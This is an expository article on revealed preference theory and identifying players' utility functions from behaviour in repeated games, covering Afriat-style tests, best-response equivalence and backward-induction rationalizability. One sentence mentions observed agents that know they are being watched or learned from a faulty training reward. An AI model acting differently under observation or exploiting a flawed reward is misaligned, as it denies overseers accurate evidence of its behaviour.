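# Revealed preference and the inference of agent utilities from behaviour in repeated games

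## What is observed and what is to be inferred

Revealed preference is the idea that an agent's choices are evidence of its preferences. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study consumers, and economists have since applied it to many other settings. One of the harder ones is the repeated game, in which the same agents face the same situation many times and each one's result depends on what the others do. The owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road play such a game when they post their prices every morning. An observer can record every price and wants to infer from them how much each owner values a shared high price compared with, say, a day of taking the other's customers. A utility function represents these values by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

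Samuelson started from the idea that a shopper who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the corresponding consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another day. Later economists built formal tests of whether any utility function fits a finite list of purchases. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson had hoped to rid economics of unobservable things, including utility. The research programme he founded nevertheless produced methods for deriving utility functions from choices.

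The shop is an easy case because a shopper who takes x gets x. A player in a game picks only an action, and the outcome also depends on what the other players do, so the choice reflects the player's beliefs about them as well as the player's preferences. In *Philosophy of Game Theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen say that decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, while a player in a game has to judge how likely an outcome is by thinking about how the other players will reason. When the game is repeated, the choice may also depend on its effect on later rounds. A station owner who keeps the price high, for example, may be giving up profit today to avoid a price war tomorrow.

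### The game and its terms

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat, and the repeated game is the whole sequence of rounds. The running example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with one unknown number, α. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
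|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | α, α | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

When α is between 0 and 2, defecting gives a player a higher payoff in any single round whatever the other does (2 rather than α if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −1 if the other defects), although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These payoffs are utilities, not money. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen stress the convention that a payoff includes everything that affects a player's choice except beliefs. If a player likes seeing the other do well, α already includes that. An experimenter who pays subjects one dollar each for mutual cooperation therefore still does not know α.

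A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against given strategies of the others. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the running example. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the example it is 0, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the player's best reply is to defect as well.

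The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). A low δ can reflect impatience or a good chance that the game will stop. The continuation payoff is the value to a player of everything that follows the current round.

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives an action after every possible history of play, including histories that never occur. The record of play contains only the actions the players took in each round. In two rounds of the running example, a player has five situations to plan for, one at the opening and one after each of the four possible results of round one. That makes 2⁵ = 32 strategies, while the record shows only two of that player's actions. With three rounds there are 2²¹ strategies, a little over two million, and the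 record shows three actions.

A strategy may not be entirely in the player's own mind. Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that the usual reading of "strategy" does not match how game theorists apply the concept. One reason, as Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain, is that a strategy must specify what a player would do after departing from it, which no ordinary plan of action does. The theory needs this instruction because the opponents must expect something in that event. Rubinstein proposed reading this part of the strategy as the opponents' belief about the player. On that reading, an observer who wants to infer the whole strategy must also know something about what the opponents believe.

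Histories that never occur matter because they are where threats would be carried out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including those that never occur. This is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out if the relevant history occurred.

### One record, several explanations

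Suppose the opponent follows the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the player defects and then to defect for ever. A player who knows this and always cooperates collects α in every round, worth α/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects collects 2 at once. After that the opponent defects for good, the best reply is to defect too, and the continuation payoff is 0. So cooperating pays when

α/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or equivalently δ ≥ (2 − α)/2.

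At α = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so a player who values mutual cooperation at 1 will cooperate if the next round counts for at least half as much as this one. If both players follow a version of the grim strategy in which a defection by either one permanently ends cooperation, their strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium at the same threshold, because defecting for ever is a best response to an opponent who does the same. The threat to defect is therefore credible, but it never appears in the record because both players keep cooperating.

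Suppose two players each face a grim opponent. The first has α = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, so it cares relatively little about mutual cooperation but a lot about the future, and its threshold is 0.7. The second has α = 1.6 and δ = 0.25, so its threshold is 0.2. Both cooperate in every round, and their records are identical however long they play. The observer can conclude only that α + 2δ is at least 2, which could be due to a high α or a high δ. If a player had defected in the first round, the observer would have learned that α + 2δ is at most 2, and the endless mutual defection that followed would have added no information.

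Applying Samuelson's method to each round, as if it were a purchase, gives a wrong answer. The player could have had 2 by defecting against a cooperator but took α by cooperating, so α appears to exceed 2, though it does not for either player.

Even the inequality depends on what the player expected the opponent to do. Suppose the player believes that the opponent will punish a defection for one round and then go back to cooperating. Defecting earns 2 now and 0 in the next round, while cooperating earns α in both, so the player cooperates only if α(1 + δ) ≥ 2. At α = 1, no discount factor below 1 satisfies this condition. A player with α = 1 and δ = 0.9 therefore cooperates with a grim opponent and defects against the forgiving one, though its preferences are the same in both cases.

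### Whether choices define payoffs

Economists and philosophers disagree about what an observer of such a record is looking for. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that the choices come first and the payoffs merely record them. In passages that Lehtinen (2011) quotes in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore imagines a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and asks what Adam would do if he knew Eve would cooperate. If Adam would defect, the theorist writes a larger number for lone defection than for mutual cooperation. On this view, the larger number can't explain why Adam defects, because the theorist chose it to reflect that he would. Binmore also concludes that anyone who cooperates in what looks like a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma was not actually playing one.

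Lehtinen replies that players' choices in a game cannot define the payoffs of that same game, because the theory predicts equilibrium play. If the theory is right, an observer never sees what players would have done in situations that equilibrium play doesn't reach. I would give this argument little weight where real players make mistakes and experiment.

The second reason, which holds regardless, is that players never get to choose between all pairs of outcomes. In the running example, a player picks a row of the table and the opponent picks the column. No action in a single round selects mutual cooperation over mutual defection, yet the observer wants to measure the gap between those two outcomes, α against 0. Strictly, a player cannot even choose between α and 2, because both players move at the same time and each chooses between two gambles on what the other will do.

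Lehtinen also gives a small game in which treating choices as preferences gives the wrong answer. Player 1 goes left or right, and player 2 then chooses the outcome. After left, player 2 chooses between A, worth 2 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and D, worth 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. After right, the options are B, worth 3 and 2, and C, worth 0 and 3. Player 2 would pick A on the left and C on the right, so player 1 goes left and gets 2. An observer who concluded that player 1 prefers A to B would be mistaken, because player 1 likes B best and goes left only because player 2 would choose C over B.

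Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that problems of this kind are grounds for abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thought economists had turned a fair demand for testability into a ban on mentioning subjective states. Lehtinen retells a later example of Hausman's, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy would rather she accepted than refused, but none of his choices could reveal that preference, because Elizabeth makes that decision.

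A fallback for Binmore's position is that payoffs describe what players would choose if offered the outcomes directly, outside the game. Lehtinen accepts this as an account of what payoffs mean but denies that it helps anyone find out what they are. An experimenter could try making the offer, for instance by finding the odds at which a player would swap a middling outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst. But the outcome itself may change when it is taken out of the game. A player may resent losing 1 to a defector but not mind losing 1 to a coin toss, and the experimenter has to know that about the player before interpreting the swap.

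The other approach is to treat payoffs as hypotheses and choices as the evidence that tests them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the corresponding view that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with electrons and other things that scientists cannot observe directly. Beck adds an argument about beliefs, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who knows only what Sam ate will infer that Sam likes wasabi and mispredict the next meal. In a repeated game, choices likewise depend on beliefs about the opponent, so an observer who ignores those beliefs can misread a player's payoffs, as the example of the forgiving opponent showed.

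The behavioural reading still has defenders. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that theorists must appeal to an agent's beliefs when they describe the options, but maintains that preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. For inference from games, this concession removes most of the practical difference between the two readings, because once the description of an option includes what the player expects the others to do, both camps have to find out the same things. The hypothesis reading has the advantage that it alone can state the observer's problem, which is that α has a value that the record may not show.

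Choices can test a claim about payoffs only in combination with an assumption about how players choose. Lehtinen points out that when experimental subjects depart from a prediction, the fault may lie in the assumed payoffs, the equilibrium concept or the assumption that the players are rational. An experimenter who assumes an equilibrium concept to measure payoffs cannot use the same data to test that concept. Binmore similarly points out that if theorists may choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour in a finite game of perfect information is compatible with backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first.

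Binmore's remedy is to ask whether the payoffs predict anything new. Roughly half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and he notes that a utility function with some concern for others explains this no better than a habit carried over from repeated dealings. But subjects change their play markedly with experience, so a function fitted to beginners mispredicts their later choices. A similar test would distinguish the two players who cooperate with a grim opponent. If the lone defector's payoff rose from 2 to 2.5, the patient player would still cooperate, because permanent cooperation is worth 0.6/0.2 = 3 to that player, while the other would defect, because it is worth only 1.6/0.75, or about 2.13.

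An observer who works with hypotheses must first determine which features of a utility function behaviour could reveal, whether any utility function fits the record, and how much the assumption of equilibrium rules out. It may rule out little in a repeated game, because patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. The observer then tries to separate the structure of the interaction from the size of the payoffs, and to bound or estimate α, assuming either equilibrium or a model of learning or error. If the record contains too little information, the observer can test the agent by offering payments and choosing its opponents, while allowing for agents that know they are being watched or that learned from a faulty training reward. Finally, the observer tests the inferred utility function on a changed game.

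## Deciding which features of a utility function behaviour can show

A player's best-response correspondence lists the player's optimal strategies against every possible strategy of the others, or every belief about their strategies. If two utility functions produce the same correspondence, an observer cannot tell them apart by watching a player who always chooses optimally. In a game played once, a great many utility functions share the same correspondence. Repeating the game removes most of this ambiguity, but only for an observer who knows the whole correspondence, which contains far more than a record of play.

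### Units, zero points and constant payoffs

Multiplying the running example's payoffs at α = 1 by 10 and adding 5 gives 15 for mutual cooperation, −5 for a lone cooperator, 25 for a lone defector and 5 for mutual defection. This is a positive affine transformation, so it changes none of the player's choices, even between gambles. Against a grim opponent, the player still cooperates exactly when δ is at least 0.5. A transformation that preserves only the order of the outcomes can change the player's choices. For example, raising the original payoff for mutual cooperation from 1 to 1.9 keeps the order the same but lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05.

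The observer can therefore set the payoffs of two outcomes to any numbers, as long as the better outcome gets the higher one. Setting mutual defection to 0 and lone defection to 2 adds no assumption beyond that ordering. *How much can we identify from repeated games?* (Abito and Chen, 2021), the source of the running example, also sets the lone cooperator's payoff to −1, which is a substantive assumption about the player. Each player also has a separate scale, so behaviour can't show that one station owner cares more than the other about a price war.

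The multiplier has to be positive. Multiplying by zero would make every outcome equally good, and a player with constant payoffs has no reason to prefer any action, so constant payoffs are consistent with every record of play. An analyst who searches for utilities under which the observed play is optimal will always find this uninformative solution, and has to exclude it by assumption, for instance by requiring that some alternative be strictly worse. The full correspondence would make that assumption unnecessary, because it lists all the optimal strategies, and for a player with constant payoffs every strategy would always be optimal. A record contains only the action taken and doesn't show whether another would have done as well.

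### Payoffs that depend only on what the others do

In a one-shot game, the observer also misses anything the player gets from the others' actions alone. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives the example of adding 10 dollars to a player's payoff in every outcome where the opponent uses his third strategy. The player gets the 10 dollars or not whatever she does, so her best responses stay the same. In general, if u is a player's payoff function, a is the player's own action and b stands for the others' actions, then

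u′(a, b) = w·u(a, b) + c(b), with w > 0,

has the same best responses as u. The term c(b) cancels whenever the player compares two actions against the same b. When w = 1, the games with payoffs u and u′ are strategically equivalent.

The hidden term can determine whether the game is a dilemma. In the running example at α = 1, subtracting 2 from the player's payoff whenever the other cooperates makes the payoffs −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever the other does. The player now gains nothing from the other's cooperation, so there is no dilemma, but the player still behaves in a single round exactly as in the original game. One-shot behaviour therefore cannot show whether a player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

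*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) treats learning a game up to strategic equivalence as enough for most practical uses, because equivalent games have the same approximate Nash equilibria. They also have the same approximate correlated equilibria, in which players follow a mediator's recommendations and none gains much by disobeying. An observer can ignore c(b) when only predicting one-shot play, but not when judging whether the players are better off in one equilibrium than in another, because c(b) may reverse the answer.

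### Best-response equivalence

Different payoffs can have the same best responses even when they are not related by the formula above. The simplest case is when one strategy is never optimal. In one round of the running example, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the best-response correspondence is "always defect" for every α below 2 and every payoff below 0 for a lone cooperator. An observer who knew the whole correspondence would learn only that α is below 2, not its value.

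In *Best Response Equivalence*, Morris and Ui (2003) worked out how far this ambiguity extends. They call two games best-response equivalent if every player has the same best responses in both. In one of their examples, each player has three strategies, and x and y are positive numbers. The player's own strategy is on the left.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
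| **Player plays 1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **Player plays 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player plays 3** | −2y | −y | y |

Strategy 2 is a safe choice, while the payoffs from strategies 1 and 3 depend on what the other player does. The player chooses strategy 1 or 3 only if its expected payoff is above 0, and no belief about the other player makes both expected payoffs positive. Changing y from 1 to 10 multiplies the gains and losses from strategy 3 by ten but doesn't change whether its expected payoff is positive, so the best responses are the same for all positive x and y.

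The value of y does affect how the player ranks the two bets when both are worse than strategy 2. Suppose x = 1 and the player thinks the other will play 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Strategy 1 then has an expected payoff of −0.8, and strategy 3 has an expected payoff of −0.5 if y = 1 and −5 if y = 10. The player chooses strategy 2 in either case, but if strategy 2 were unavailable, the choice between the bets would reveal whether y is 1 or 10. Removing an agent's preferred option can therefore reveal features of its utility function that its choices from the full set of options never show.

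Under Morris and Ui's general condition, apart from exceptional cases, two games are best-response equivalent if and only if the same pairs of strategies can tie for best under some belief in both games and, for each such pair, the payoff gap between the strategies in one game is a fixed positive multiple of the gap in the other. The multiple may differ from pair to pair. In the example, strategies 1 and 2 can tie for best, as can 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 cannot, so x and y can be scaled independently. If every pair can tie for best, the multiple must be the same for all pairs, and the only remaining ambiguity is the one given by the formula with w and c(b).

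This matters for economic applications, where actions often have a natural order and returns diminish. Suppose a petrol station can set ten prices and that, whatever the owner believes about the rival, expected profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the price goes up. Suppose also that every price is best under some belief. Morris and Ui's result implies that the profit gap at each of the nine steps between neighbouring prices can be multiplied by its own positive number without changing any best response. An observer of one-shot pricing could learn the beliefs at which the owner would move from one price to the next, but not how large the profit gap at one step is relative to the gap at another.

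*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (Tewolde and Conitzer, 2024) studies rules that change each payoff based only on its old value and its place in the table. Such a rule preserves the best responses in every game only if it has the form w·u + c(b), where c(b) may vary with the others' actions. The same is true of rules that preserve the Nash equilibria in every game. Tewolde and Conitzer call transformations of this form positive affine. Their result is consistent with that of Morris and Ui, who compare particular games. Multiplying the payoffs of strategy 3 by ten doesn't change behaviour in Morris and Ui's example, but it would change the player's choice in a game where strategy 3 pays a sure 1 and strategy 1 a sure 5.

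So an analyst who knows nothing about a game can count on strategic equivalence and rescaling, but has to examine the game to find any further ambiguity, which can be difficult. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for all games unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from assuming that the opponents randomise independently. Morris and Ui allow any belief about the opponents, including that their actions are correlated, and linear programming can then efficiently decide whether the best responses are the same.

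### What repetition reveals

Lee and Stewart (2016), in *Identification of payoffs in repeated games*, proved that repetition removes nearly all of this ambiguity when the players see each other's past actions (full monitoring). If the game lasts enough rounds and the players are patient enough, then under a weak condition the best-response correspondence of the repeated game determines the payoffs up to a positive affine transformation. The term c(b) and the separate multipliers are therefore no longer hidden.

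The running example at α = 1 shows how this happens. Add 2 to the player's payoff whenever the other cooperates, so that mutual cooperation pays 3 and lone defection pays 4. Defecting still earns exactly 1 more than cooperating in any single round. Against a grim opponent, however, the player now compares 3 in every round with 4 once and 0 afterwards, and cooperates if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/4.

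With the original payoffs the threshold was 1/2, so a player with δ = 0.4 would cooperate with the bonus of 2 but defect without it. The player's behaviour now shows the bonus because the grim opponent's future cooperation depends on the player's current move. By defecting, the player loses the bonus in all later rounds.

The grim opponent tests only some of the payoffs. A player who faces it either cooperates for ever or defects for ever, and never has a reason to cooperate with someone who is defecting. The lone cooperator's payoff could be −1, −3 or −100 and the player's best response would be the same. To expose it, an opponent has to make the player accept that payoff in return for something better. One such opponent, which could be called demanding, defects in the first round. If the player cooperates in that round, it cooperates for ever after, whatever the player does next, and otherwise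 it defects for ever. If the lone cooperator's payoff is s, the player can pay the entry price and then defect against a cooperator in every later round, which is worthwhile if

s + 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.

The threshold is 1/3 when s = −1 and 3/5 when s = −3. The table compares five sets of payoffs, each listed in the order mutual cooperation, lone cooperator, lone defector, mutual defection. The last two columns give the lowest δ at which the player cooperates in the first round.

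| Change to the payoffs | Payoffs | Best action in a single round | Grim opponent | Demanding opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1, 2, 0 | Defect | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Multiply by 10 and add 5 | 15, −5, 25, 5 | Defect | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Add 2 when the other cooperates | 3, −1, 4, 0 | Defect | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Subtract 2 when the other cooperates | −1, −1, 0, 0 | Defect | Never | Never |
| Lower the lone cooperator's payoff to −3 | 1, −3, 2, 0 | Defect | 1/2 | 3/5 |

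An observer can't vary a player's δ to find these thresholds, but can vary an opponent's probabilities instead, because the best-response correspondence also covers opponents who randomise. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the game has two rounds. The opponent cooperates in the first round. In the second, it cooperates with probability p if the player cooperated in the first, and defects otherwise. The player will defect in the last round either way, so cooperating in the first earns 1 + 0.8 × 2p, while defecting earns 2. The player switches to cooperation when p reaches 0.625. With the bonus of 2, the switch comes at about 0.31. If the opponent instead gives its reward one round later, the original player switches at 0.78125, and 0.625 divided by 0.78125 is 0.8, which is δ. The whole correspondence can therefore distinguish impatience from a low α, though a record of constant cooperation with a grim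 opponent cannot.

The demanding opponent also shows why the theorem requires a patient player and enough rounds. A player with δ = 0.8 who loses 3 by cooperating alone would need at least three later rounds against a cooperating opponent to make up for it, since two are worth only 2.88. In a game of three rounds or fewer, no opponent could induce this player to cooperate with a defector, and the observer could not measure the loss. If δ were below 0.6, even endless cooperation from the opponent would not make up for the loss. The opponent must also be able to see the player's actions in order to reward them.

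Inferring the full utility function from behaviour also requires some condition on the game. A player whose three actions are worth 1, 0 and −5, regardless of what anyone else does, will take the first action in every round. No opponent can give the player a reason to switch, so the gap between 0 and −5 never affects behaviour, however long the game lasts.

### Players who ignore their own influence

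Repeated play can reveal c(b) only if the player takes account of how its actions affect what the others do later, and many models of learning leave this out. One example is the no-regret learner, an agent whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single fixed action throughout, with the others' actions held as they were. Suppose the others cooperated in 60 of 100 rounds and the agent gets a bonus of 2 for each of those rounds. The bonus adds 120 both to what the agent earned and to what any fixed action would have earned, so its regret is unchanged. A no-regret learner without the bonus could therefore produce any record that one with the bonus could.

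In the running example at α = 1, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by exactly 1 in every round, holding the other's action fixed, with or without the bonus. Average regret therefore equals the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated, so a no-regret learner has to cooperate less and less often. Against a grim opponent, it ends up defecting almost all the time under either set of payoffs, whereas a forward-looking player with δ = 0.4 cooperates for ever if the bonus is present. Lee and Stewart's theorem applies to forward-looking players like this one, so it does not contradict the finding that no-regret learners never reveal terms like the bonus.

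Agents that follow fictitious play, in which each player responds optimally to the average of the other's past actions, can reveal even less. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) calls two-player games "dynamically equivalent" if they have the same best-response correspondences, because fictitious play uses nothing else. An observer could watch two such agents play Morris and Ui's three-strategy game for ever without learning whether y was 1 or 10. What an observer could learn about payoffs therefore depends on how the agents choose as well as on the game. An analyst who mistakes a no-regret learner for a patient strategist might conclude from its constant defection that it places no value on the other player's cooperation.

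### The response rule and the record

According to Abito and Chen, Lee and Stewart's theorem requires the analyst to know a player's full best-response correspondence, or at least the best response to one particular strategy. Either is much more than a record of play contains. Even a single best response is a full strategy, and Abito and Chen think it unlikely that anyone could observe one.

Suppose that, in the test with probability p, the observer knows the opponent would reward cooperation with probability 0.7 and sees the player cooperate in the first round. The observer learns that the player's switching point is at most 0.7. To find that it is 0.625, the observer would need to see the same player in further games against opponents whose probabilities of rewarding cooperation are just above and just below 0.625, and the player would have to know the probability each time. In an ordinary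 record of play, the observer doesn't know p.

The theorem is best read as showing what is possible in principle. If its condition holds and patient players interact for long enough, their behaviour can eventually reveal every feature of the payoffs except their unit and zero point. An observer who can choose the opponents or offer payments may be able to obtain some of the responses missing from the record, while one who has only the record can only put bounds on the payoffs.

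## Testing whether any utility function fits the record

Before putting bounds on α, an observer can ask whether any utility function fits what the players did. An observer rationalises a record by finding utilities under which the assumed theory predicts the observed behaviour. If no such utilities exist, the theory is wrong for these players, and an estimate of α that relies on it is worthless. The tests economists built for the shopper also apply to games, but they are unlikely to reject a wrong theory unless the observer has seen the same players in several different situations.

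### The test for a single chooser

Suppose a shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, written (1, 2), on a day when prices are (1, 2). On a second day, prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 1). Each bundle costs 5 on the day she buys it, and the other would have cost 4. On the first day she could have bought (2, 1) and had money left for more of either good, so if she always wants more, she strictly prefers (1, 2). By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies that she strictly prefers (2, 1), so no utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases.

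This pair breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, but an inconsistency can also involve a longer chain, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference excludes cycles of every length by requiring that, if a chain of purchases reveals x to be at least as good as y, the shopper never buys y when x would have cost strictly less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that utility maximisation implies nothing beyond this axiom. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the theorem for N purchases, where the shopper buys bundle xₖ at prices pₖ. The purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function that rises with quantity rationalises them, and this holds if and only if there are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that

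φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) for every pair of purchases k and s.

Here φₖ is the utility of bundle k, and λₖ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on day k. Under the inequality, bundle s can't be better than bundle k by more than the value of the extra money s would have cost on day k. In the example, p₁·(x₂ − x₁) = 4 − 5 = −1, so φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁, and the same calculation for day 2 gives φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

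If the shopper had bought the bundles the other way round, each purchase would have cost 4 and the alternative 5. Setting every φ to 0 and every λ to 1 then satisfies the inequalities. The resulting utility function is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, where x₁ and x₂ are now the quantities of the two goods. A linear program can run this check on any list of N purchases, with N² inequalities in 2N unknowns. Researchers have also run it on language models, which a later section covers.

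Passing the test shows only that some utility function fits the record. Any increasing transformation of that function fits equally well. Krishnamurthy also points out that if any function fits a finite list of purchases, a continuous and concave one does too, so the data can never show that the shopper's true utility has jumps or increasing returns. The test must assume that she wants more, because otherwise a constant utility function would fit any record.

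### Letting the available actions vary

Restricting players' actions in a game can take the place of a price change. In *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, Sprumont (2000) supposed that an observer sees the outcomes players choose under every possible restriction of their actions, and asked when these outcomes are the Nash equilibria of a single underlying game. Two players with two actions each would have to play nine restricted games, while two petrol stations with ten possible prices each would have to play more than a million.

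*The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (Lee, 2011) states Sprumont's answer as two conditions. Persistence under contraction requires that an outcome chosen in a larger game also be chosen in any smaller game that still contains it. When only one player has a choice, it also requires that if any outcome chosen in the larger game survives in the smaller one, every outcome chosen in the smaller game was also chosen in the larger. Persistence under expansion requires that an outcome chosen in two games also be chosen in the game that pools their actions.

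Suppose each station can set a high or a low price. A regulator fixes the right-hand station's price at high, and the left-hand owner chooses high. The regulator then fixes the left-hand price at high, and the right-hand owner chooses high. Neither owner gains by changing price alone, which is all a Nash equilibrium requires, so two high prices must be an equilibrium when both owners are free to choose. If the observer knows that the free owners would never settle on two high prices, no payoffs can make all three facts consistent with Nash equilibrium. Seeing them set two low prices once does not show this, because the game may have both equilibria. Sprumont's test assumes that the observer has seen every equilibrium.

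Patient players can fail the contraction condition while maximising stable payoffs. In the running example at α = 1, suppose both players follow the grim strategy with δ above 0.5 and cooperate in every round. If the observer then removes the opponent's option to defect, the player has no punishment to fear, so it defects and collects 2 every round. Mutual cooperation was the outcome of the larger game and is still available in the smaller one, but the player no longer chooses it. A test that treats each round as a separate game would wrongly reject equilibrium play here because it ignores the link between rounds.

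Lee also found that behaviour must meet only one extra condition to fit a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players choose two outcomes in the same game, they must also choose the outcomes formed by swapping one player's action between them. Two drivers who are willing to both keep left or both keep right, but not to keep to different sides, violate this condition, so an observer can tell without knowing any payoffs that their interests are not directly opposed.

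For players who move in turn and see each other's moves, Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, found conditions that are necessary and sufficient for subgame-perfect play. The observer knows the game tree and sees the outcome of every version of it that leaves out some of the endings. In one of their trees, player 1 either ends the game at B or passes to player 2, who picks L or R. Their conditions are as follows:

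- A player's choices between pairs of endings never form a cycle.
- If play passes through a decision point on its way to an ending, play that starts at that point reaches the same ending.
- At every decision point, the player prefers the ending that follows to the one that any other move would have led to, as shown by a game with only those two endings.

Suppose player 2 picks L over R, and player 1 passes when only L and B remain. If player 1 then ends the full game at B, the last condition fails, because passing would have led to L, which player 1 has shown they prefer to B.

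Another of their examples shows why it matters which player moves at each point. The outcome is L when L and R remain, B when B and L remain, and R when B and R remain. A single person who chose this way would have cyclic preferences. Two players can rationally produce these outcomes if player 2 prefers L to R and player 1 ranks R first, B second and L last. In the full game, player 1 foresees that player 2 would choose L, and so takes B. Ray and Snyder (2013), in *Observable implications of Nash and subgame-perfect behavior in extensive games*, study the same question for both kinds of equilibrium.

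### When the observer does not know the tree

An observer who sees only which alternative a group ends up with, and not the game tree that led to it, cannot test whether the group used backward induction. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, proved that for any rule that picks one alternative from each available set, some finite game tree produces exactly those picks by backward induction.

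Their strangest case with three alternatives is a group that picks 1 over 2, 1 over 3 and 2 over 3, but picks 3 when all are available. Their tree needs five players, here called Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and Eve. Ann moves first, ranks 1 above 3 above 2, and passes the decision to Bob or Cat. Bob chooses between 1 and 2 and prefers 2. Cat ranks 2 above 3 above 1 and passes the decision to Dan or Eve. Dan chooses between 1 and 3 and prefers 3, while Eve chooses between 1 and 2 and prefers 1. If Bob, Dan or Eve's preferred alternative is unavailable, that player takes the other. The table shows the outcome of each player's turn.

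| Available | Bob | Dan | Eve | Cat | Ann (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

When all outcomes are available, Ann can get only outcome 2 through Bob or outcome 3 through Cat, so she chooses 3. If outcome 2 is removed, Bob can choose only outcome 1, which Ann prefers to both 2 and 3.

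*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extended the theorem to groups that may pick several alternatives, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extended it to groups that pick at random. If the observer knows the tree and who moves at each point, a test is possible again, because Ray and Zhou's conditions then apply. Bossert and Sprumont add that some patterns also become impossible if each alternative may appear at only one ending, whereas alternative 1 appears at three endings in their own tree. An observer of a repeated game normally knows the order of moves, so the theorem is mostly a problem for inferences from final outcomes alone, such as the published decisions of a committee.

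### Adding structure to get a sharper test

Even when the rules of the game are known, Nash equilibrium can be nearly impossible to refute. In *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, Carvajal (2004) studied players who each choose a number between limits that change from one observation to the next. Some data would contradict equilibrium, but he concluded that the test has no power in practice and that a researcher should expect the data to pass before seeing them. Because a player's utility may depend on the others' actions in any way, two observations can conflict only if the others did exactly the same thing in both, which hardly ever happens when actions vary continuously.

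Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, therefore tested for a narrower class, potential games, and applied the test to an energy market. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions tracks every player's incentive to change course. The running example at α = 1 is one. Defecting always gains a player exactly 1, so the number of defectors serves as the potential, and it is highest at mutual defection, the one-shot equilibrium. The test itself, which Rahul Deb devised, replaces Afriat's separate utility for each chooser with a common potential φ, while each player p keeps its own λ:

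φₛ ≤ φₖ + Σₚ λₖᵖ pₖ·(xₛᵖ − xₖᵖ) for every pair of observations k and s.

The common potential φ lets the test compare observations in which opponents acted differently. The test also needs a price vector that changes between observations, and it applies to concave potentials.

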